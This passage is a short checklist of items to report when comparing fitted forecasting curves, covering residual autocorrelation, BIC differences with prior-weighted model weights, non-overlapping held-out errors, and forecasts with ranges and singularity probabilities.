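- A plot of the residuals in date order and the correlation between neighbouring residuals. If they are correlated, the scores after the likelihood allows for it.
- The BIC differences, not only the name of the winner, and the resulting weights under at least two sets of prior probabilities.
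- The held-out errors for each curve, at a horizon as close as the data allow to that of the real forecast, along with the number of test periods that do not overlap.
- Each curve's forecast with its range, including curves that lost narrowly. If any curve has a singularity, the probability of reaching it by given dates, and medians in place of means.
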